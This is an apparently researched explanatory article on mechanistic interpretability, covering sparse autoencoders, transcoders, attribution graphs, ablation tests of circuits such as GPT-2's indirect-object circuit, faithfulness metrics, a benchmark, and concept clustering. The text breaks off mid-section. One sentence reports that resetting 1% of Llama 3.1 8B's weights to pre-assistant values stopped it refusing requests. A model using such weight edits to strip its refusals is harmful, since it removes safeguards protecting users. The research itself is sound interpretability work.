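# Evaluating explanations of concept clusters and small parameter subsets in neural networks

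## Concept clusters, parameter subsets and the explanations built on them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers in this field explain a behaviour by identifying internal parts of a network and describing what they contribute to it. These parts may form a concept cluster, a group of internal signals that researchers treat as one concept, such as "Texas", or a parameter subset, a small part of the network's weights that supposedly produces the behaviour. Researchers have applied both kinds of explanation mainly to language models, the networks behind chatbots.

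### Weights, activations and the next token

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying simple nonlinear functions. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the intermediate results, which depend on the input.

A convenient example is the small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It has 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,277) and looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each. The vectors then pass through four layers. Like nearly all language models, it is a transformer, which means that each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

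Attention moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes a proportion for each token so far and adds up information from those tokens in those proportions. The proportions are called the attention pattern. In "The princess lost her crown", for example, attention can move information about the princess to the position of "lost". The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a weight matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. The 3,072 numbers in the middle are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

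Both blocks add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this for layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the residual stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. After "The princess lost", the model of Bushnaq and colleagues gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

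### Latents, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Anyone with access to a model can print out these numbers, but they will learn very little from them. Researchers want latents, which are single directions or units in the activations that each represent a recognisable concept. Many neurons don't qualify because they respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept as a combination of neurons. This arrangement is known as superposition.

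The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few latents from a large dictionary. The encoder takes an activation vector z and computes

h = σ(z·W_enc + b_enc)

and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the result:

ẑ = h·W_dec + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If z has d entries, h has m entries, with m much larger than d. Each entry of h gives the strength of one latent on this input, and the matching row of W_dec gives that latent's direction. Training minimises

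‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths, so it pushes most of them to zero. A larger α leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

Nothing in this formula refers to concepts. People or other language models add the labels afterwards, by looking at the texts on which a latent is most active or the output words that its direction makes more likely. The labels can be wrong even in easy cases. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. From text examples alone, they took one latent (which they call a "feature") to stand for sums ending in 5, but it responded specifically to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

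An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how an MLP got from its input to its output. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the MLP itself: it takes the MLP's input and learns to give the same output through a few active latents. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a latent computed at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The estimated MLP output at layer ℓ is then

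ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ)·a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

where a(ℓ′) holds the latent strengths at layer ℓ′. Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLPs gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer language model, their largest transcoder had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active on an average token. The replacement model's top next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. They had left out the easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident, but a gap of this size still matters for anyone who wants to explain the original.

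### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues bring the replacement model closer to the original by working on one prompt at a time. They hold the attention patterns at the values the original model produced and add a fixed error term for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. On that prompt, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same outputs as the original. It may still compute them differently, so they also test their graphs by changing activations in the original model.

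An attribution graph is a map of this corrected computation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s)·w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the direct connection between the two. The weights of all the edges into a latent add up to that latent's input, before the threshold that decides whether it is active. A short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune. With their default settings they keep about a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.

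*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes one such graph, for Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and then "Texas" and "say a capital" together lead to "Austin". The model appears to take an intermediate step instead of going straight from Dallas to Austin.

Holding attention fixed limits what the graphs can explain. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model came to attend to that word, which is the interesting part. They call their graphs "essentially useless" for behaviours of this type.

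### Why one latent or one neuron is rarely enough

In the Dallas graph, "Texas" is a label for several latents. Such labels are common because dictionaries of latents tend to divide concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no single latent that was active on all of them. Each latent covered only some of the prompts, and latents became more specific as the transcoder grew, which is called feature splitting. In a related fault, feature absorption, a general latent does not activate in some cases because more specific latents have taken them over. For example, a latent for American cities might not activate on New York and Los Angeles.

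The researchers dealt with this by grouping latents by hand into what they call supernodes. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents were active on "Digital", each for a different spelling or context of the word. The model only had to complete an acronym, so only the initial D mattered, and all three latents had positive edges to the same later nodes. Treating them as one unit lost nothing on that prompt, but it might lose a good deal on a prompt about digital cameras.

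Neurons, by contrast, are often said to cover too much. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits the standard example, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and now thinks the field drew the wrong lesson from such cases. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main role when each neuron's positive and negative activations were counted separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report something similar for a newer Qwen model, though they grant that some neurons do mix concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases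 they sampled.

These results considerably weaken the case against neurons but do much less to weaken the case for groups. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Superposition may also remain elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater.

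Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using plain neurons and no trained dictionary. Their automatic method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and these fell into six groups much like those that earlier work had found with transcoder latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using neurons instead of latents therefore changes what goes into the groups, but someone still has to form them.

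### Explaining by activations and explaining by weights

The claim that two neurons together represent Texas is about what is active on an input. It implies that both neurons are active when Texas is relevant, and that changing them together should change whatever depends on Texas. When Arora and colleagues suppressed two such neurons in Llama, the model still answered with a state capital, but of a different state. This result supports the label, but it doesn't show which weights the model uses to get from Dallas to Texas, or from Texas to Austin.

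Now take the claim "these six pieces of weight matrix produce the pronoun", which comes from Bushnaq and colleagues' work on "The princess lost her crown". They split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term, or subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix built from two vectors, u and v. Applied to an activation vector x, it gives u multiplied by the number v·x, so it responds to one direction in its input and adds one direction to its output. The decomposition splits the 24 matrices in the model's four layers into about 10,000 subcomponents that are actually used. For every token, each subcomponent has a causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how much the model's output depends on it. On an average token, about 205 subcomponents have a causal importance above zero.

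A search for the smallest set of subcomponents sufficient to predict "her" found six, on two paths. Two in the first layer's MLP and two in the last layer's attention detect that a princess is female and carry this information to the position of "lost". The other two, in the third layer's MLP, respond to the verb and make a pronoun likely. The model still predicted "her" when all other subcomponents were ablated (removed from the computation). A harsher ablation showed that other subcomponents also contribute, so the six are enough to produce the word but don't fully explain how the intact model predicts it.

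This second claim is about the parameters that act on the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameters are the better target for explanation, because a transcoder is a different kind of function from the network it imitates, and its latents are hard to trace back to weights that an engineer could edit. Their method also applies to attention, which attribution graphs over transcoder latents hold fixed. It also seems to avoid feature splitting. When they varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the transcoders they trained for comparison used more latents roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

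However, the evidence comes from small models, and units found in weights can also be mixed. One of the six subcomponents behind "her" is active on female names and in a range of unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones. The two approaches are not fully separate, because finding out when a given piece of weight matters requires activations. A parameter subset can also be a handful of individual matrix entries instead of rank-one pieces.

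Claims about concept clusters and parameter subsets refer to a network's internals, while more familiar kinds of explanation may not. A ranking of input words might place "princess" first for the prediction of "her", and a summary of the whole input-output function might be that the model matches pronouns to the subject's gender. Neither describes anything inside the network, so either could fit two models with quite different internals equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require a mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities within the model, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false.

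## Turning an explanation into an ablation test

If certain parts of a network produce a behaviour, the behaviour should fail without them. An ablation test checks this by removing those parts and measuring how the model's output changes. This gives stronger evidence than finding a concept in the model's activations with a probe, which is a classifier trained to read the concept off them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

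The same procedure works for a cluster of latents and for a set of weights, although researchers developed much of it on attention heads. Each attention block contains several heads, which compute separate attention patterns and move separate information. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the 144 heads of the language model GPT-2 small help it complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Their explanation is a circuit, a set of parts that carry out a task together. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

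### Stating the claim

As it stands, that description is hard to refute. A testable version needs five things, which for this circuit are:

- The parts: 26 heads, each at particular positions in the sentence. They make up 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.
- The behaviour: preferring the indirect object ("Mary") to the subject ("John").
- The inputs: sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.
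- The output measure: the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The intact model averages 3.56.
- The refuting result: a large fall in this difference when the model has only the 26 heads to work with.

Wang and colleagues define their criteria with words like "small" and "high" instead of a cut-off. It seems better to set a number before running the test, because it is easy to adjust an explanation afterwards to fit the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be hard to vary, so that a small modification can't make them fit contrary results. They mention two teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed plausible mechanisms that contradict each other.

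The list also applies to other kinds of parts. For the six subcomponents behind "her", the only input is one prompt, and the measure could be the probability of "her". If Llama still answered "Austin" after researchers suppressed its two "Texas" neurons, that would count against the claim about those neurons.

### Choosing a replacement value

Later layers need a value from every part they read, so removing a part means replacing its value with another. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways this can hurt the model. The first is deletion, where the model loses the information the part carried, and only this damage shows how much the part contributes. The second is spoofing, where the replacement value introduces false or contradictory information. If a head that normally passes on "Mary" passes on "Susan" instead, the model loses the right name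 and also receives a wrong one.

Zero is the simplest replacement. It suits SAE latents fairly well, since most are zero on any given token. But a head or a neuron may never output zero in normal use. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average activation as a constant.

They used the mean instead. Mean ablation removes what varies across a set of reference prompts and keeps what is constant. Their reference sentences used the same templates with three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a name comes next without favouring any name. Resample ablation takes the value from another prompt chosen at random. This value is realistic, but it carries details of the other prompt, which can cause spoofing.

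Counterfactual ablation reduces this problem by taking the replacement value from a matched prompt that differs only in the detail of interest, such as one name. Li and Janson think it was the best of the earlier methods where good prompt pairs exist. But good pairs take ingenuity to write and may not exist for more general behaviours. The replacement value also depends on the original prompt, so it can retain some of the information the ablation was supposed to remove.

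Their own proposal, optimal ablation, replaces the part's value with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M(x; a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the intact model's output on prompt x, M(x; a) is its output when the part has the fixed value a, L measures the difference between the two outputs, and E is the average over prompts. In practice, gradient descent estimates a*, starting from the mean. No constant carries information about the particular prompt, so zero, the mean and a* all delete the same information, and any extra damage from zero or the mean must be spoofing. The same argument applies to resample ablation. On IOI sentences, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Most of the importance that the older methods measured in this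 setting therefore came from the replacement values.

Optimal ablation is less reliable, however, on narrow sets of prompts. On a single prompt, the best constant and the mean both equal the part's original value, so ablating with either changes nothing. And if the right answer to every prompt is "her", a constant can push the model towards "her" without any contribution from the parts under test. The prompts and their right answers therefore both need to vary.

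Weights can also be reset to their values in an earlier version of the model. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) restored 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before the model was trained as an assistant. The model stopped refusing requests but kept its capabilities.

### Choosing an output measure

Logit difference is popular because it picks up partial effects. A fall from 3.56 to 0.5 is a large change even though the right name still has the higher logit. But the metric compares only two tokens. Suppose "Mary" and "John" have logits of 15 and 11, and an ablation lowers them to 8 and 4. The difference is still 4, but a third word with a logit of 10 would now be the model's answer.

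Accuracy, the share of prompts the model gets right, is easier to interpret, but it changes only when an ablation is strong enough to change an answer. It can therefore miss a part that contributes a little on every prompt.

KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after the ablation:

KL = Σ P(t)·log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

where P(t) is the intact model's probability for token t and Q(t) is the ablated model's. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This makes it a strict test of whether a circuit reproduces the model, including the model's mistakes. It may be too strict for a narrow claim, since the score also changes with tokens that have nothing to do with the claim.

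Cross-entropy is −log Q(t), where t is the token that comes next in the text. An ablation can lower cross-entropy by removing a part that made the model's predictions worse, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the ablated model behaves like the original. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's outputs with the intact model's predictions instead of the correct labels, which makes sense when the aim is to explain the model rather than improve it.

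### Removing the part, or keeping only the part

A named part is necessary if the behaviour fails when researchers remove it and keep the rest. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they keep it and remove the rest. In these terms, Wang and colleagues' main test is one of sufficiency. They compare the average logit difference of the whole model, F(M), with that of the circuit when everything else is ablated, F(C). The gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which they call faithfulness, was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's 3.56.

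Later work usually subtracts a baseline, because a model may show some of the behaviour even without any of the parts in question. The normalised score is

score = (kept − empty) / (full − empty)

"Full" is the intact model's result, "kept" is the result with only the named parts intact, and "empty" is the result with all the candidate parts ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the empty one 0.5. If a circuit reaches 3.3, its score is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8.

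Another circuit that reaches 4.7 scores 1.2. This is not better than 1, because the circuit shows more of the behaviour than the model it is meant to explain, which means that the ablation also removed something that normally suppresses the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found heads that do this, called negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. An explanation that leaves them out can score above 1. Scores above 1 can also hide failures in an average. For example, scores of 1.6 and 0.4 on two prompts average to 1.0, although the circuit matches the model on neither.

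The corresponding score for necessity is (full − removed)/(full − empty), where "removed" is the result without the named parts. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) call this score "kill" in *Slaying the Hydra*. If removing the circuit lowers the example's logit difference from 4.0 to 1.2, kill is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8.

### Redundant parts and self-repair

The two tests can disagree, most obviously when a model has spare parts. Imagine that parts A and B each compute the answer and that the model needs only one of them. Removing them might give these results:

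| Parts removed | Logit difference | Kill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0 |
| A | 3.9 | 0.03 |
| B | 3.9 | 0.03 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 1 |

A is sufficient but not necessary. Anyone who removes the parts one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Keeping only A gives a normalised score of 0.97, which may lead to the mistaken conclusion that A is the whole explanation.

Wang and colleagues use a similar example to motivate two further criteria. A circuit C is complete if it goes on behaving like the model M when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit,

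|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K means C without K. If the proposed circuit is A alone, take K to be A. The circuit is now empty and gives 0.5, while the model still has B and gives 3.9. The gap of 3.4 shows that something is missing.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no idle parts. For every part v, there should be some set K of other parts in the circuit for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

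is large. With A and B both in the circuit, A looks idle until B is gone. Taking K to be B gives 0.5 without A and 3.9 with it, so A belongs in the circuit. In effect, this is a necessity test for each part that allows researchers to remove its substitutes first.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. They then used a greedy search to maximize the gap and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full logit difference, so the circuit is not complete. (Worst-case ablation also searches for damaging ablations, but among the parts that are unimportant according to an explanation.) All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

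A simpler circuit with fewer heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, so it matched the model more closely than the main circuit, whose gap was 0.46. But testing random subsets was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. With the keep-only test alone, a researcher could easily have preferred the worse explanation.

In the toy example, A and B are always active. Real models can also have parts that take over only after another part fails, which researchers call self-repair. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had started doing the same job. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". This can happen because the ablation removes the name movers' contribution from the residual stream, which changes the inputs to later heads and therefore their outputs. Wang and colleagues suspect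 that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backups.

Self-repair can make backups look more important than the parts they back up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a loss of 0.74 from removing the backup name movers but only 0.14 from removing the name movers themselves. They then held later parts at their values from the intact run, so that these parts could not react to the removal. The order reversed, with losses of 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

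Holding later parts fixed during an ablation shows what the ablated part contributes when the model runs normally, while letting them react shows whether the model can compensate for its loss. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs the second test. Fixing later parts also doesn't always improve results. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used it in an automatic search for circuits, fixing all the eligible heads lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, and on a Qwen model it improved one measure and worsened two.

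### How much the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same ablation method. They then retested the IOI circuit with several reasonable variations. The original 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads at particular token positions. Ablating connections between heads gave much higher scores. Ablating a connection changes the input to only one later part of the network, whereas ablating a head changes the input to every later part. Scores tended to be lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every position than at particular ones. Across these variations, the same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%, where a negative score means that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct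 one.

The connection-level result is awkward for the original explanation. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so this version of the test fits their hypothesis best, but its median score was well over 100%.

The order of averaging also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio of circuit to model. Taking the ratio for each prompt first and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. The ratio can become enormous when the intact model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied widely among ordinary prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

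Some of this variation is justified. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose exact program they knew. It outputs the proportion of x's so far in a string, and one of its connections supplies only the positions of the characters. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, because the positions are the same in every string, but zero ablation removes it. Whether the connection belongs in the "true" circuit therefore depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Similarly, zero ablation suits an IOI claim that includes how the model knows a name should come next, while mean ablation suits one where that knowledge is assumed.

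Spoofing probably explains some of the rest. Li and Janson compared Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit with computer-optimised circuits. Under the older ablation methods, optimised circuits with fewer connections had 84–85% less error than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less.

The scores aren't necessarily arbitrary, but a score of 87% means little unless the reader knows which ablation method produced it. The method should also fit the claim. Researchers should ablate connections to test a claim about connections, and ablate at particular token positions to test a claim about those positions.

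### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes many of these choices so that researchers can compare methods directly. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and tasks that include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual prompt that supplies the replacement values. In the circuit track, entrants rank a model's components or connections, and the benchmark computes the normalised score for circuits of different sizes, starting at 0.1% of the model.

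Two numbers summarise the resulting curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, so overshooting raises the result. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so overshooting counts as an error and 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) suggests CPR for finding parts that help a model do well and CMD for explaining what the model actually does. CMD is therefore the relevant measure for judging explanations.

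Arad and colleagues describe a contest on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods. On IOI, random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7, while the best methods reached 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the model. Results were worse on harder tasks, such as difficult science questions, where the best listed method for Llama had a CMD of 0.18. One team improved its results by averaging the scores of several methods. Another discarded connections that seemed to help on some samples of the training prompts and hurt on others.

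In September 2026, the Matryoshka method of Arora and colleagues took first place on the circuit leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so a score of 5.6 reflects a lot of overshooting. Arora and colleagues criticise CPR for this and for being dominated by large circuits. A random ranking gets about 0.25 from circuits containing at least half of the model alone.

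Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026 with their own search method on twelve combinations of model and task. Measured by 1 − CMD, their method totalled 9.1 out of a possible 12, and the Matryoshka circuits totalled 1.0. The comparison used circuits of whole components rather than the connection-level circuits that lead the official ranking, so the result may not carry over exactly. But a method can clearly be excellent at finding parts that boost a behaviour and poor at reproducing the model. The Matryoshka ranking did better on the small circuits that are easiest to understand, because its score rose earlier.

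Another track of the benchmark is closer to concept clusters. Entrants say where and how a model represents a concept, such as the continent a city is on. The benchmark then changes that representation and checks whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

### Random controls and held-out prompts

Removing enough of any model will break it, so a large effect from removing a named group is weak evidence by itself. A matched random control is the same intervention on a random group of the same size and similar activity. If a cluster of ten latents stands for "Texas", removing it should damage answers about Texas much more than removing ten other latents that are about as active on the same prompts.

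Matching on activity is essential for latents because so few are active at once. In the largest transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues, fewer than one in 11,000 random draws of ten latents would include one that was active on a given token. Removing a group with no active latents does nothing, so almost any cluster would have a larger effect. Drawing many random groups also makes sense, since a single group could be unusually harmful or harmless to remove.

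A group can beat this control and still be the wrong explanation, because it may contain parts that the model needs for everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also measure the damage to other tasks. Their "net" score is the kill score on the target task, capped at 1, minus the average kill score on the other tasks, counting negative kill scores as zero. A circuit with a kill score of 0.8 on its own task and an average of 0.5 on the others has a net score of 0.3. In a Qwen model, one gradient-based ranking method matched the best methods' kill scores on four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three tasks because it chose many of the same heads regardless of the task.

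The test prompts should also differ from those that researchers used to find the parts, because any search over thousands of components will find some that fit the names and wordings in its sample. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise distinguish an explanation's accuracy on the data it was based on from its success on new data. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the private test sentences for IOI contain names and objects absent from the public data.

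New names in old templates are still a fairly easy test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-2 circuits that keep 5% of the connections. One circuit, found using IOI sentences with two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on sentences of that kind, which is already poor, and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should struggle when both names occur twice. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. GPT-2 small then preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted a sentence about John instead, to control for the added length, the rate was 0.4%. The prediction was right, but they grant that someone could have thought of these sentences without the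 circuit. They also found that the heads that normally respond to the second "John" now attended to the second "Mary" as well, which their analysis of the original sentences had not covered.

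## Grouping latent concepts into clusters

Before researchers can ablate a concept cluster, they need a method for deciding which activation vectors, latents or neurons count as one concept. They have clustered a model's activation vectors directly, clustered the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and grouped the nodes of attribution graphs by what they do on particular prompts. These methods can produce very different groups because they use different criteria for what counts as the same concept.

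### Clustering hidden states

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, clustered the activation vectors of seven 12-layer models, including BERT. They call their method ConceptX. They ran news sentences through each model and kept about 25,000 different words, with ten occurrences of each. Every occurrence has its own vector, or hidden state, in every layer, so a word with two senses can end up in two clusters. Within each layer, the procedure is:

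1. Treat every vector as a cluster of its own.
2. Merge the two clusters whose union adds least to the total variance within clusters. This is Ward's criterion, and it uses squared Euclidean distance.
3. Repeat until 1,000 clusters remain.

The researchers chose 1,000 clusters by judgement because two standard methods for choosing the number gave unreliable results. They aimed for a balance between many tiny clusters and a few huge ones, and they report that other settings led to similar findings.

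To label the clusters, Sajjad and colleagues compared them with existing categories, such as parts of speech, suffixes and groups of related words from the WordNet database, and required a match of at least 90%. In most of the models, about half of the clusters matched a category, with a range of 43.6% to 72.4%. The two highest scores belonged to multilingual models. These models split words into many short fragments, and many of their clusters are groups of words that share a fragment, so a match doesn't guarantee an interesting concept. Sajjad and colleagues think the unmatched clusters show that the models have learned concepts with several facets that no existing category covers. Some of these clusters could also be accidents of the clustering, and the matching score can't distinguish them from learned concepts.

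In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) use such clusters to explain single predictions, with a method called LACOAT. They note that a word like "trump" can be a verb or a surname, so highlighting the word doesn't show which sense the model used. They cluster the hidden states of the training text in the same way, into 400 clusters for tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and 600 for others. For a new sentence, they use a gradient-based method to find the tokens that account for half of the total influence on the prediction. Hierarchical clustering has no built-in rule for placing a new vector, so they train a logistic regression to predict which cluster it belongs to. ChatGPT then describes what the sentence has in common with the members of that cluster, without seeing the model's prediction.

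The clusters were most informative in the last layer. In sentiment tasks, the most influential token there was usually a special token that represents the whole sentence, so the cluster consisted of similar training sentences. In one case, BERT mistook a negative review for a positive one. The matching cluster contained reviews of mixed sentiment, and ChatGPT found no clear relation between them, which is a useful warning sign. But when four annotators rated 50 explanations, they mostly judged that ChatGPT's text neither helped nor hindered them.

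LACOAT's classifier must assign every token to an existing cluster, even a token unlike anything in the training text. It also gives each vector exactly one concept, whereas an SAE treats it as a sum of many concepts. If Linsefors is right that the residual stream compresses many concepts into few dimensions, a single cluster can at best capture the dominant concept.

### Codebooks as a cheaper alternative

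Hierarchical clustering compares every vector with every other. With 200,000 vectors there are about 20 billion pairs, which Sajjad and colleagues estimate would need around 400 GB of memory. Vector quantisation avoids this by learning a fixed list of vectors, called the codebook, and replacing each hidden state with its nearest entry. All tokens whose hidden states are replaced by the same entry form one concept.

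In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a codebook to predict a higher layer from a lower one, such as layer 12 of RoBERTa from layer 8. During training, the method picks at random among the five nearest codebook entries, favouring closer ones, so that more of the codebook gets used. A decoder network then reconstructs the higher layer, using the original lower-layer vectors as well as the codebook's output. Garg and colleagues included the original vectors so that fine detail could bypass the codebook, leaving it free for higher-level concepts, but this means a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the codebook carries the important information. In their human evaluation, annotators who saw the concepts could work out the model's prediction 78% of the time, against 54% with hierarchical clusters.

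A simpler version by Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, works within one layer. An encoder turns a hidden state h into a vector z, the nearest codebook entry e replaces z, and a decoder produces a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25·‖z − e‖²

The first term keeps information about the original state, and the second keeps the encoder's output close to its codebook entry. After training, the researchers represent each concept by the average of the encoded vectors assigned to its entry.

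They measured the computation required to cluster hidden states from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. K-means, the standard fast method, starts with a chosen number of centres and alternates between assigning each vector to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it.

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook | 9 minutes for 500,000 vectors | 2.5 GB for 500,000 vectors |
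| K-means | 7 minutes for 500,000 vectors | 17.5 GB for 500,000 vectors |
| LACOAT | 3.5 hours for 100,000 vectors | 229 GB for 200,000 vectors |

The memory figures are for GPU memory in the first two rows and ordinary memory in the last, but this hardly affects the conclusion. LACOAT failed beyond 200,000 vectors. It is less clear that codebooks give better concepts. For Llama 2, Yu and colleagues ranked k-means best of the three methods on news articles and LACOAT best on film reviews. Codebooks also share LACOAT's main limitation, which is that each vector gets one concept from a list of fixed length.

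### Clustering latents by direction or by joint activity

With an SAE, the task is to decide which latents belong together. Feature splitting is a good reason to do this, since a large dictionary may contain a dozen latents for what a person would call one concept.

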